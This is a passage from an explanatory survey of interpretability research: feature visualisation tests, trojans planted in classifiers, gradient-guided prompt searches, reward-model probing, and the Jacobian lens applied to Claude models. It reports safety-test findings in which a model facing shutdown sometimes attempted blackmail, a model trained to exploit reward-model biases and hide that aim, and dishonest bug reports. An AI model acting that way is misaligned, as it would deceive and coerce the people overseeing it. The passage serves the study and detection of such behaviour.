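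| Small, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Standard size, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower on both tasks than the same-sized network trained with labels. The test may have favoured such networks, because the researchers chose features for their importance in recognising ImageNet categories. Networks whose features responded in small, well-defined areas tended to have higher clicking scores (rank correlation 0.91).

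Colin and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between capability and interpretability, and concluded that the two are unrelated. Six networks are too few to support that conclusion. Every correlation between interpretability and performance on classification and segmentation was negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so the data don't rule out a trade-off.

DINOv2 had the highest confidence and the lowest clicking score. People can feel sure of a wrong interpretation, which is a reason for caution about ratings of how clear a picture looks, such as those Zhou and colleagues collected for DINOv3.

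### Replacing the participants with a program

Experiments with people are too slow to cover the thousands of units in a typical network. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) automates the two-way choice with a program. It compares each of the two new photographs with the photographs that most excite the unit, and picks the closer match. The share of correct choices can serve as the unit's score. Its references are photographs because people had done worse with optimised pictures.

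Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published another automated version in 2024. According to Colin and colleagues, its scores correlate with human results, and most of the differences between networks come from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other scores, including "clarity", how easy it is to see a common theme in a unit's example images, and "polysemanticity", whether those images contain several distinct themes. It also compares these scores with human judgement in user studies. Such checks are necessary because automated scores can be misleading. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automated measures of explanation quality with experiments on people and found that the automated measures did not reflect what helped people.

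However, a score can agree with people's choices without measuring truth. The photographs that most strongly activate the grass unit described earlier all have cows in them. After seeing them, a person and a program would both choose a cow in a meadow over a street as the image that activates the unit more. Both would score perfectly, but the person might still wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

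### Planting faults in a classifier

Researchers can avoid this problem by building a cause into the network, so that they know the right answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50 classifier. Each made the network give an unrelated label when a particular trigger appeared:

- Four triggers were small patches. A smiley face pasted anywhere in a photograph led to the label "bullfrog".
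- Four were styles. Giving a photograph the texture of elephant skin led to the label "ice cream".
- Four were ordinary objects. A fork anywhere in the scene led to the label "cicada".

Half of the patches and styles worked only on one category. A green star, for example, made the network label wallets as orangutans. The researchers planted the faults by continuing to train the network on data in which they had altered or relabelled about one in 3,000 photographs for each patch or style and one in 1,500 for each object. This lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

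They then ran nine tools that construct images to reveal what triggers a label. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten images per fault and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. The table shows the average percentage of people who chose correctly.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, which reconstructs a trigger under limits on its size | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
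| Feature visualisation of hidden units, using waves | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation of the output, using waves | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation of hidden units, drawn by a small network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation of the output, drawn by a small network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch, optimised to change the label of other photographs | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
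| RFLA-Perturb, which makes such patches with an image generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen, which retrains the generator to make them | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE, which finds real image patches with a similar effect | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine tools together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Feature visualisation did no better than guessing when it built pictures from waves, the coordinates that *Feature Visualization* recommends. Accuracy for the same outputs rose to 37 per cent when a small network generated the pictures instead. The classifier and its faults were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the search made the pictures.

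Using an image generator also raised the score for adversarial patches from 30 to 47 per cent. This is evidence for strong priors, because people were choosing the right trigger and not just rating a polished picture. But the triggers were mostly everyday things that a generator trained on photographs can draw well. A generator might help much less with a fault that has an unfamiliar trigger.

None of the 100 people who saw the output pictures drawn by the small network identified elephant skin, and none identified wood grain. If they had been guessing, the chance of no correct answers for either fault would have been less than two in a million. The pictures probably led people to a wrong option, unless people shared a preference for another answer.

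People identified the object faults far more often than the style faults, even though styles changed the network's answer in 82 to 100 per cent of cases and objects in only 31 to 43 per cent. Styles may be harder for the tools to reproduce or for people to recognise. The form of the question may matter too, since people chose objects from written descriptions but matched patches and styles to images.

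Casper and colleagues also tested 16 methods, including saliency maps, that highlight the important parts of a given picture. These methods had an advantage because the pictures already contained a trigger patch. Most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking the patch. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures the effect, beat it consistently.

### Is the picture wrong, or is it hard to read?

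A low score in these tests can mean that the picture is misleading or that people can't interpret a correct one. Casper and colleagues also tested CLIP on the same questions, and one result hints at the second problem. For the clownfish patch, CLIP put 90 per cent of its confidence on the right answer when given output pictures made with waves, while only 19 per cent of people chose it. But CLIP also favoured the clownfish with several other tools, so it may have been biased towards that option, and it did worse than people overall.

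A picture can also be correct without showing the fault. The network presumably gives a high "bullfrog" score to ordinary bullfrogs as well as to smiley faces, so a picture of a bullfrog would correctly show something that raises the score, but finding the fault requires looking for what else raises it.

The same difficulty arose in the competition that followed, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered a form of feature visualisation, found that maximising a class's score tended to bring out its ordinary features and hide the planted ones. They changed the objective, but their results still showed the problem. Yun and colleagues entered a refined version of RFLA-Gen that explicitly discouraged patches resembling the target category. They won the main contest by beating the 49 per cent target set in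 MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

The organisers had hidden four extra faults in the network, triggered by spoons, carrots, chairs and potted plants, and invited entrants to find them by any means. Yun and colleagues found all four, as did Nicolson, whose method produces words instead of pictures. The method turns a word into a direction in the network's internal activity and uses the gradient to measure how much moving in that direction would raise a class's score. Two other teams found three faults, and one team found one.

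Both teams that found all four faults compared the faulty network with a clean one. Nicolson looked for words that affected the faulty network more, and Yun and colleagues compared which categories each network confused. An auditor looking for a fault that arose in ordinary training may have no clean network to compare against, because another network trained on the same photographs could have learned the same fault.

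### Planted faults and learned ones

Casper and colleagues point out that planted faults tend to have a strong link between trigger and label, so real faults may be harder to find. But nobody would think to check for an arbitrary link such as the one between forks and cicadas, while people might guess some learned faults from what usually appears together in photographs.

Their tool SNAFUE provides some evidence about learned faults. It first uses a generator to make patches that push photographs towards a wrong label. It then searches about 265,000 real image patches for those that produce activity near the network's output similar to that of the generated patches. Finally, it pastes the best real candidates into photographs to test whether the label changes.

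The researchers tried this on a ResNet-18 in which they had planted nothing, using 5,000 pairs of categories that the network already tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 real patches selected, 6.9 per cent produced the wrong label at least half the time. Some suggested an understandable mistake. For example, young children made the network label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Others were stranger, with cats making it label envelopes as cartons.

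The method was much less successful with unrelated categories. When the researchers tried to make the network classify pictures of clothing as traffic objects, only one of 1,000 real patches worked at least half the time, although the generated patches usually did. A generated patch can therefore expose a weakness in the network without leading researchers to a natural object that has the same effect.

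## What does the search return when the input is text?

A search for text that strongly activates part of a language model can return near-ordinary sentences or strings of word fragments and punctuation, depending on how heavily it penalises improbable text. The aim is the same as for images, but the search can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel's brightness, because no word lies one hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

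### Estimating the effect of a swap

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and computes everything else from these lists. We can follow a gradient from one embedding, but the point we reach is almost never the embedding of an actual token. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes earlier attempts to search for text with gradients. Replacing the optimised embedding with that of the nearest token could leave only a weak response, and smooth approximations to the choice of token had worked moderately well only on smaller models.

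The gradient is more useful for choosing between whole tokens. Suppose we write a token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the same result as looking up the token's row, but a multiplication has a derivative and a lookup does not. Let w_i be the embedding of the current token, w_j that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the response a with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

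a(with j) − a(with i) ≈ (w_j − w_i) · g

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, about the size of Gemma's, that covers 2.56 million swaps.

The estimate assumes the response changes linearly between the two embeddings, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the response is v₁ + 2v₂ − v₁², and the current token is at (0, 0), where the gradient is (1, 2).

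| Embedding of the replacement | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | −6 |
| (1, 0.7) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The estimates rank the three tokens in exactly the wrong order. A program therefore has to run the model on a sample of promising swaps and keep the one that works best. Zou and colleagues introduced this procedure, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023 to attack chat models, and interpretability researchers later adapted it. Because the program tests every sampled swap on the model, a bad estimate can waste a trial but can't make a prompt seem more effective than it is.

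*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how noisy the estimates are for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Among swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, those near the top were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but they produced a disproportionate share of the largest improvements. Many helpful swaps, mostly to punctuation and formatting tokens, had very poor estimates.

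### From fluent and weak to strange and strong

GCG usually returns gibberish, since nothing in it favours coherent text. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text in a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_i H_i

Here f(t) is the chosen response, and H_i is the negative log probability a language model gives token i, given the tokens before it. The average of H_i is the prompt's cross-entropy, and the exponential of that average is its perplexity. The penalty serves the same purpose as −log p(x) in the image search. Researchers had to approximate that term for photographs, but a language model computes an explicit probability for any text.

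The best value of λ differs between features, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each selected for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. At every step it makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token changed, and picks the best of all 256 for each λ. Every 30 steps it discards all but one prompt, which helps the search escape local optima.

In one test, Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token prompts that would make Pythia-12B, an open language model, predict "dog". They banned that word from the prompts because the search otherwise tended to repeat it. The table shows three of the prompts they kept. The lead is the score of "dog" minus the highest score of any other token, and the last three columns show values from the formula for L_λ.

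| Prompt | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.15** |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.12 |
| "canine not running", then fragments of code | 4.57 | 6,718 | **3.69** | −4.24 | −83.55 |

Each prompt scores best at a different λ. Passages of 12 tokens from Pythia's training text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The first prompt's cross-entropy is within one standard deviation of that average, the second's is within two, and the third's is more than four away.

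They also ran EPO 60 times on a single neuron of Pythia-12B. The prompts that activated it most strongly contained phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and "so if", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" also activated it strongly. Few people would write that, but the search piles up whatever raises the response, much like the pieces of bell pepper scattered over an optimised picture. The misspellings are more informative, because one would have to scan a great deal of text to find them.

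Across the 60 runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, while many unrelated prompts produced weaker ones, so a single run could have missed the pattern. For another neuron, even the prompts that activated it most strongly had no clear theme.

EPO's advantage over real text also depends on how strange the prompts are allowed to be. In searches for prompts that aligned the model's internal activity with random directions, EPO found the best prompts when cross-entropy had no limit. With a limit of 6, a scan of 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better.

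### Two benchmarks for sparse autoencoder features

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) includes 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The features vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The published results cover only the 102 Gemma features. The benchmark scores each method on the prompt that activates the feature most strongly, among those with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because very low values often indicate repetition.

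EPO produced a stronger activation than the best examples from a text corpus for about 95 per cent of features. It beat GPT-4o, which had seen those examples and a description of the feature, for 97 per cent. Graham and colleagues also tried a variant that periodically keeps the most active tokens and has a second language model rewrite much of the rest. This variant beat ordinary EPO for 60 per cent of features.

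On average, EPO's activations were 3.11 times the reference value for each feature, compared with 0.85 times for the corpus examples. These multiples are rough, because the reference value is supposed to be the highest activation in the corpus, yet one corpus example scored 35 times that. The upper limit of 9 on cross-entropy is generous, since it allows a perplexity of about 8,100.

Some prompts corrected descriptions of features. Judging by its corpus examples, one feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. An existing description of another feature misled GPT-4o, but the gradient searches found that the feature responded mostly to the number 1.

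Another task was to add a sentence to a story so that the model would predict a particular word. In a story about a healthcare plan, the word was "rash", meaning hasty. EPO inserted "shingles", which made the model more likely to predict "rash" in the sense of a skin rash. This satisfied the formula. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO inserted the target word itself.

Graham and colleagues also planted secret passwords in models, much as Casper and colleagues planted triggers in an image classifier. EPO recovered one-token passwords in 5.1 per cent of cases and never recovered longer ones. If a model doesn't respond until the whole password is present, no single swap improves the score, so the search has no guidance.

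*ADAPT*, which measured the noise in swap estimates, introduced a method of the same name. The method first builds prompts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, then alternates between gradient-guided swaps and swaps to likely tokens. It keeps the prompts in separate groups so that they do not all converge on one solution. Cardoso and colleagues tested it on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They compared each prompt's activation with that of the strongest corpus example, and also ranked it against the top 15. ADAPT produced stronger activations than GCG for 70.4 per cent of features, and stronger activations than EPO for 78.6 per cent.

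The two benchmarks rank the older methods differently. EPO beat GCG for 92 per cent of features in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO for 63 per cent in the later tests. The scoring probably explains much of this. ContextBench excluded most of GCG's output as too strange, while Cardoso and colleagues counted activation alone. They also let GCG optimise six prompts independently.

### Can gibberish be informative?

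Cardoso and colleagues also asked whether fluency makes prompts easier to interpret. Three raters scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples). For GCG, which had no fluency penalty, stronger activation correlated with higher ratings (r = 0.645). Adding a moderate penalty did not significantly change the ratings. ADAPT's prompts received higher ratings than GCG's, with or without the penalty.

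This looks like the opposite of the image case, where an unconstrained search raises the response and returns noise. One likely reason is that every token is a meaningful unit or a piece of one. A search over text can put tokens in a senseless order, but it can't raise the response through changes too small to see, as a search over pixels can. The result may also depend on what the search targets, since Zhou and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features of an image network much easier to visualize than its neurons.

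The correlation may also arise simply because GCG often gets stuck, and a prompt that barely activates a feature cannot reveal much about it. Image searches usually reach high activations, yet their results can still be illegible. To compare text with images, we would need to know whether prompts become clearer as activation rises among successful text searches, and 60 features are too few to answer that well.

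The sample was not random either. The researchers chose 50 features with an emphasis on difficult ones, then added ten for which the search had beaten every corpus example. Including such extremes tends to raise a correlation. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.77.

One rater was also an author, and all three saw an explanation of each feature alongside the corpus examples. Spotting "magnet" in a jumble is easy for someone who knows the feature is about magnets. A better test would give raters only the optimised prompts and ask them to predict how the feature responds to new text.

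### Inputs that a reward model scores highly

When researchers speak of a neuron's preferred stimulus, "preferred" is a metaphor. It is more literal for a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

They then train a chat model to produce responses with high scores. As with logits, the formula constrains only the differences between scores, so we can compare scores for responses to the same prompt, but not across prompts.

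Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided gradients by restricting responses to a single token. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 256,000 tokens for models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3. An exhaustive search has no starting point or step size and cannot get stuck in a local optimum, so the ranking depends only on the model and the question.

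Of two models from the same developer, the one based on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mainly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in responses that human raters rejected as unsafe, though they did not test this.

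Asking the models for the worst thing ever did not reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "depends", scored well on both. To compare the models with people, the researchers used 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors rank things and ideas. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between people and models, compared with 0.55 between models. The visitors were not a representative sample and also saw pictures, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

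For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used a modified GCG, a gradient-guided search, on the small Gemma-based model. With the same one-word question, the search found "LOVE" with the marks for bold type, which scored 9.05, compared with 4.56 for the word alone. If the usual formula applies, the model predicts that 99 per cent of people would prefer the version with the marks. That is hard to read as a human value, and suggests that the model learned to score formatting highly.

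When they dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever, one of the highest-scoring responses ended, "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The response scored 9.68, even though its ending is ungrammatical. A chat model trained on these scores might never produce such a sentence, because developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

The difference between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues repeated the exhaustive search with 54 questions in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The difference remained when the models were trained on the same preference data with the same procedure.

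They traced it to the underlying language models by treating the difference between two such models' log probabilities as a reward. Training a model π₁ on a reward r ideally gives π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(βr), the exponential tilting described earlier, so log π₂ − log π₁ recovers βr up to a constant. The raw difference mostly picks out junk, because a token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gains 6.9, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gains only 1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied each difference by the token's average probability under the two models, which reduces the first gain to 0.0000035 and the second to 0.44. With this correction, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons of a Llama model with a Gemma model. The words a reward model scores highest therefore depend partly on its original training text, not only on what the human raters preferred.

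Reward models have flaws on ordinary responses as well as odd inputs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as new ones involving the order of answers and the styles of particular models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for such biases through readable edits. A language model proposes reasons why one response scored higher than another, such as needless length or a confident tone, and each reason must describe something a small edit could add or remove. These proposals are easy to understand but limited to what the language model can suggest, whereas a gradient search can reach responses nobody would have thought to try.

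## Can gradients read what a language model represents but does not say?

Gradients can recover some of the unspoken steps in a language model's processing, at least in large models and for concepts that a single word can name. Most of the evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes the model's internal activity as it processes an ordinary text, rather than an optimised prompt, and lists the words that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

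The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues compare this broadcasting with what they found in Anthropic's Claude models, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

### From a small change to a list of words

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers at every token position, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and updates. After the last layer, the model normalises the list and multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers in the middle layers have no such table, so their meaning isn't obvious. The Jacobian lens supplies one in four steps:

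1. Run the model on a text and record the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t.
2. Compute how a small change to h would alter the final residual stream at the same position and at every later position t′. The result is a Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of each output number with respect to each input number.
3. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in training:

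   J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

4. For any new text, multiply the activity by this average and apply the model's own output step:

   lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Sorting the results gives a ranked list of words for each layer and position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the researchers differentiated the next-to-last layer because the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts.

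Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector for one token. Apart from the normalisation, it is the average gradient of that token's logit with respect to the model's internal activity. The readout multiplies activity by gradient, so it does not depend on the arbitrary scale of individual units. It also avoids a problem with the logit gradients of image classifiers, which can change when the same function is added to every logit. Adding such a function changes every lens vector, but it shifts all the tokens' scores equally, so their ranking stays the same. It can still affect experiments that add or remove a single lens vector.

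The averaging is meant to separate words the model could use to describe its current activity from words it is about to output. Suppose activity representing a spider raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every context. In a question about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 5, but only one prompt in 1,000 is such a question. The derivative on that prompt alone would rank "eight" first. Averaged over all prompts, the increase is still 1 for "spider" but only 0.005 for "eight".

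Averaging can also hide effects. If some activity raises the score of "hot" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens would not show it.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, was an earlier way to read middle layers as words. It applies the output step directly to the middle layer, which amounts to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. This works only if the layer stores concepts along the same directions as the output does.

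Suppose the residual stream held two numbers, and the output step scored "river" by the first and "spider" by the second. Suppose also that the later layers swapped the two numbers. A middle-layer activation of (1, 0) would then lead to "spider", but the logit lens would decode it as "river". The Jacobian lens would correctly decode it as "spider", because the Jacobian is the matrix that performs the swap. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

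The tuned lens, from 2023, also uses one matrix per layer, but researchers fit that matrix and a constant term to predict the model's final output. The lens therefore learns whatever correlates with the answer. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt where the model had to work out "Mars" before answering "red". Layer numbers here and below are percentages of the model's depth.

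| Lens | Matrix applied to the activity | Top words from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Meaningless fragments up to layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | Fitted to predict the output | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivative | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

They also built six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for arithmetic, rhymes, misspellings and questions in other languages. The tuned lens came last.

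The order reverses when the task is to predict the model's next word. The tuned lens is best at this by construction, and the Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this weaker prediction as an advantage, which is reasonable if the goal is to find intermediate steps. But it means we can't judge the Jacobian lens by how well it predicts the output.

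### Swapping one concept for another

A word in a readout may have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. To test for a causal role, Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's activity and let it continue. In one experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the answer. When they swapped the amounts of activity along the "soccer" and "rugby" vectors, the model answered "Rugby".

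If V is the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors, V† is its pseudoinverse and σ exchanges two numbers, the swap is

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

If the soccer and rugby vectors have length one and are at right angles, activity containing 3 units of soccer and 0.5 of rugby would become 0.5 of soccer and 3 of rugby. Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

A lens vector is by definition a direction that raises the score of its word, which makes this result less surprising. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link between the vectors and what the model reports follows from the construction. In a second experiment, which goes slightly further, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, began its answer for it with a claim to have detected one, and added a lens vector while the model was processing the user's message. With the vector for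 "lightning", the model named lightning at the right point in its answer and not before. It named the added concept in most trials. This shows that the model could name the concept, but because the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, it doesn't show that the model could tell whether anything had been implanted.

Questions with an unstated step provide better evidence, because the swapped word is not the answer. Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and "spider" appears in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

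The "spider" vector might contain a trace of "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside commentary that Anthropic commissioned and published, raises a related possibility. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for capital cities, so that the model never goes through a separate step. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards.

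Two other examples involve a sequence of steps:

- For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of Opus 4.5's readout in that order. The first arrived around layer 71, the second about eight layers later, and the answer only in the final layers.
- Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night" with the words "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" before the model had written the second line, the ending became "morning light". The change affected the word before the rhyme, so the planned rhyme had influenced the route to it.

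### How much of a concept's activity matters?

A swap along a lens vector shows that this direction can change the answer, but other directions might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived each concept's direction without the lens. They recorded the model's activity in response to a request such as "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activity for 100 other concepts.

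The researchers then split this direction into a part inside what they call the J-space and a remainder. The J-space is the set of points that can be reached by combining only a few lens vectors with positive weights, 16 in this experiment and usually no more than 25 elsewhere. Without these restrictions, the lens vectors could reproduce almost any activity, because there are more of them than numbers in the residual stream. The part inside the J-space held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept's variance.

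They repeated the test in which the model names an item, and ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions. For those questions, they took the intermediate concept's direction from the average activity over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. Roughly 10 to 15 per cent of that direction's variance lay inside the J-space.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five words | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
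|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The concept's part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row helps explain the one above it. Later layers can reconstruct a concept from the remainder and write it back along the lens vectors. Preventing this removed most of the remainder's effect.

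The contrast between 59 and 5 per cent shows that directions in the J-space are much more effective at equal strength. It does not show that they contribute twelve times as much during ordinary processing, because the researchers scaled all the swapped pieces to the same size. A part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the full direction's length, while the remainder has about 97 per cent, so making them equal strengthens the small part nearly four times as much as the large one.

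A model can use information for some tasks without using the J-space. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activity. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout in every case, so a word's presence there does not show that the current task depends on it.

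### Removing the strongest lens vectors

The researchers also ran a broader test using ablation, which means removing something to see what fails. At each position, they removed the activity along the ten strongest lens vectors over a range of layers. They left the vectors for words the model was likely to output next, so that the test would not simply block those words. Removing activity over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while most next-word predictions in ordinary text changed much less.

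Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements and extracting answers from a passage. It fell sharply on summarising, translating, completing analogies, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets, with scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning depends on the J-space, while more automatic processing does not.

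A simpler difference between the tasks may also partly explain these results. The tasks the model could still do after ablation ask it to choose from or copy text it is given, while those it failed require it to produce its own words. Removing directions that promote words might hurt the second kind more. The school-level mathematics problems suggest this is not the full explanation, because ablation hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, even though writing out the working requires many more words. The written steps presumably replaced some of what the model would otherwise have had to hold in its internal activity.

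The review adds that a lens vector only approximates the direction a model uses for a concept, so ablating the vector may leave part of the concept in place. A task the model can still do after the ablation might therefore depend on that concept.

### A face, a test and a hidden aim

The Jacobian lens can reveal concepts that neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. According to Gurnee and colleagues, when a prompt contained a face drawn in text characters, the lens showed a coherent series of intermediate concepts as the model recognised the face. The logit lens returned mostly noise, and the tuned lens mostly predicted the blank spaces that came next in the drawing. The Jacobian lens also showed that the model had identified a fluorescent protein from its amino acid sequence.

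In another example, from a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an assistant with access to a company's email and learned that an executive planned to shut the model down that day and was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the readouts included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the lens vectors of 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", to find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour.

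| | Unaltered model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Said in its reasoning that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

According to the review, the readouts are persuasive but the ablation is less conclusive. Removing these vectors makes the model less likely to write words such as "test" and "fictional", and not writing them may change its later reasoning. Banning the words from its output might therefore have had some of the same effect. However, the unaltered model did not mention the test in 29 per cent of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in those either. This suggests that the ablation probably affected more than the wording, though the size of that further effect is uncertain. The model still did not attempt blackmail in 167 of the 180 altered runs, so recognising a test was not the only thing that restrained it.

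A model with a known hidden aim allows a cleaner check. Other researchers had trained one such model to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide this from users. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even for unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without that training, and the logit lens did not find either word in the model with the hidden aim. According to the review, this result is very impressive, but such training may leave a model representing its narrow subject all the time, which would make the aim easier to find than one that arose naturally.

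Gurnee and colleagues also changed what a model was disposed to say, then tested whether this changed how it acted. They trained Haiku 4.5 to answer requests for ethical reflection that interrupted its tasks. Its average dishonesty score when reporting on fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the tests. Removing the lens vectors of 176 related words raised the score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model left its score at 0.25. This supports a link between what a model could say and what it does. According to the review, it is weaker evidence for the lens in particular, because several theories could have predicted that the training would work.

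### What the lens leaves out

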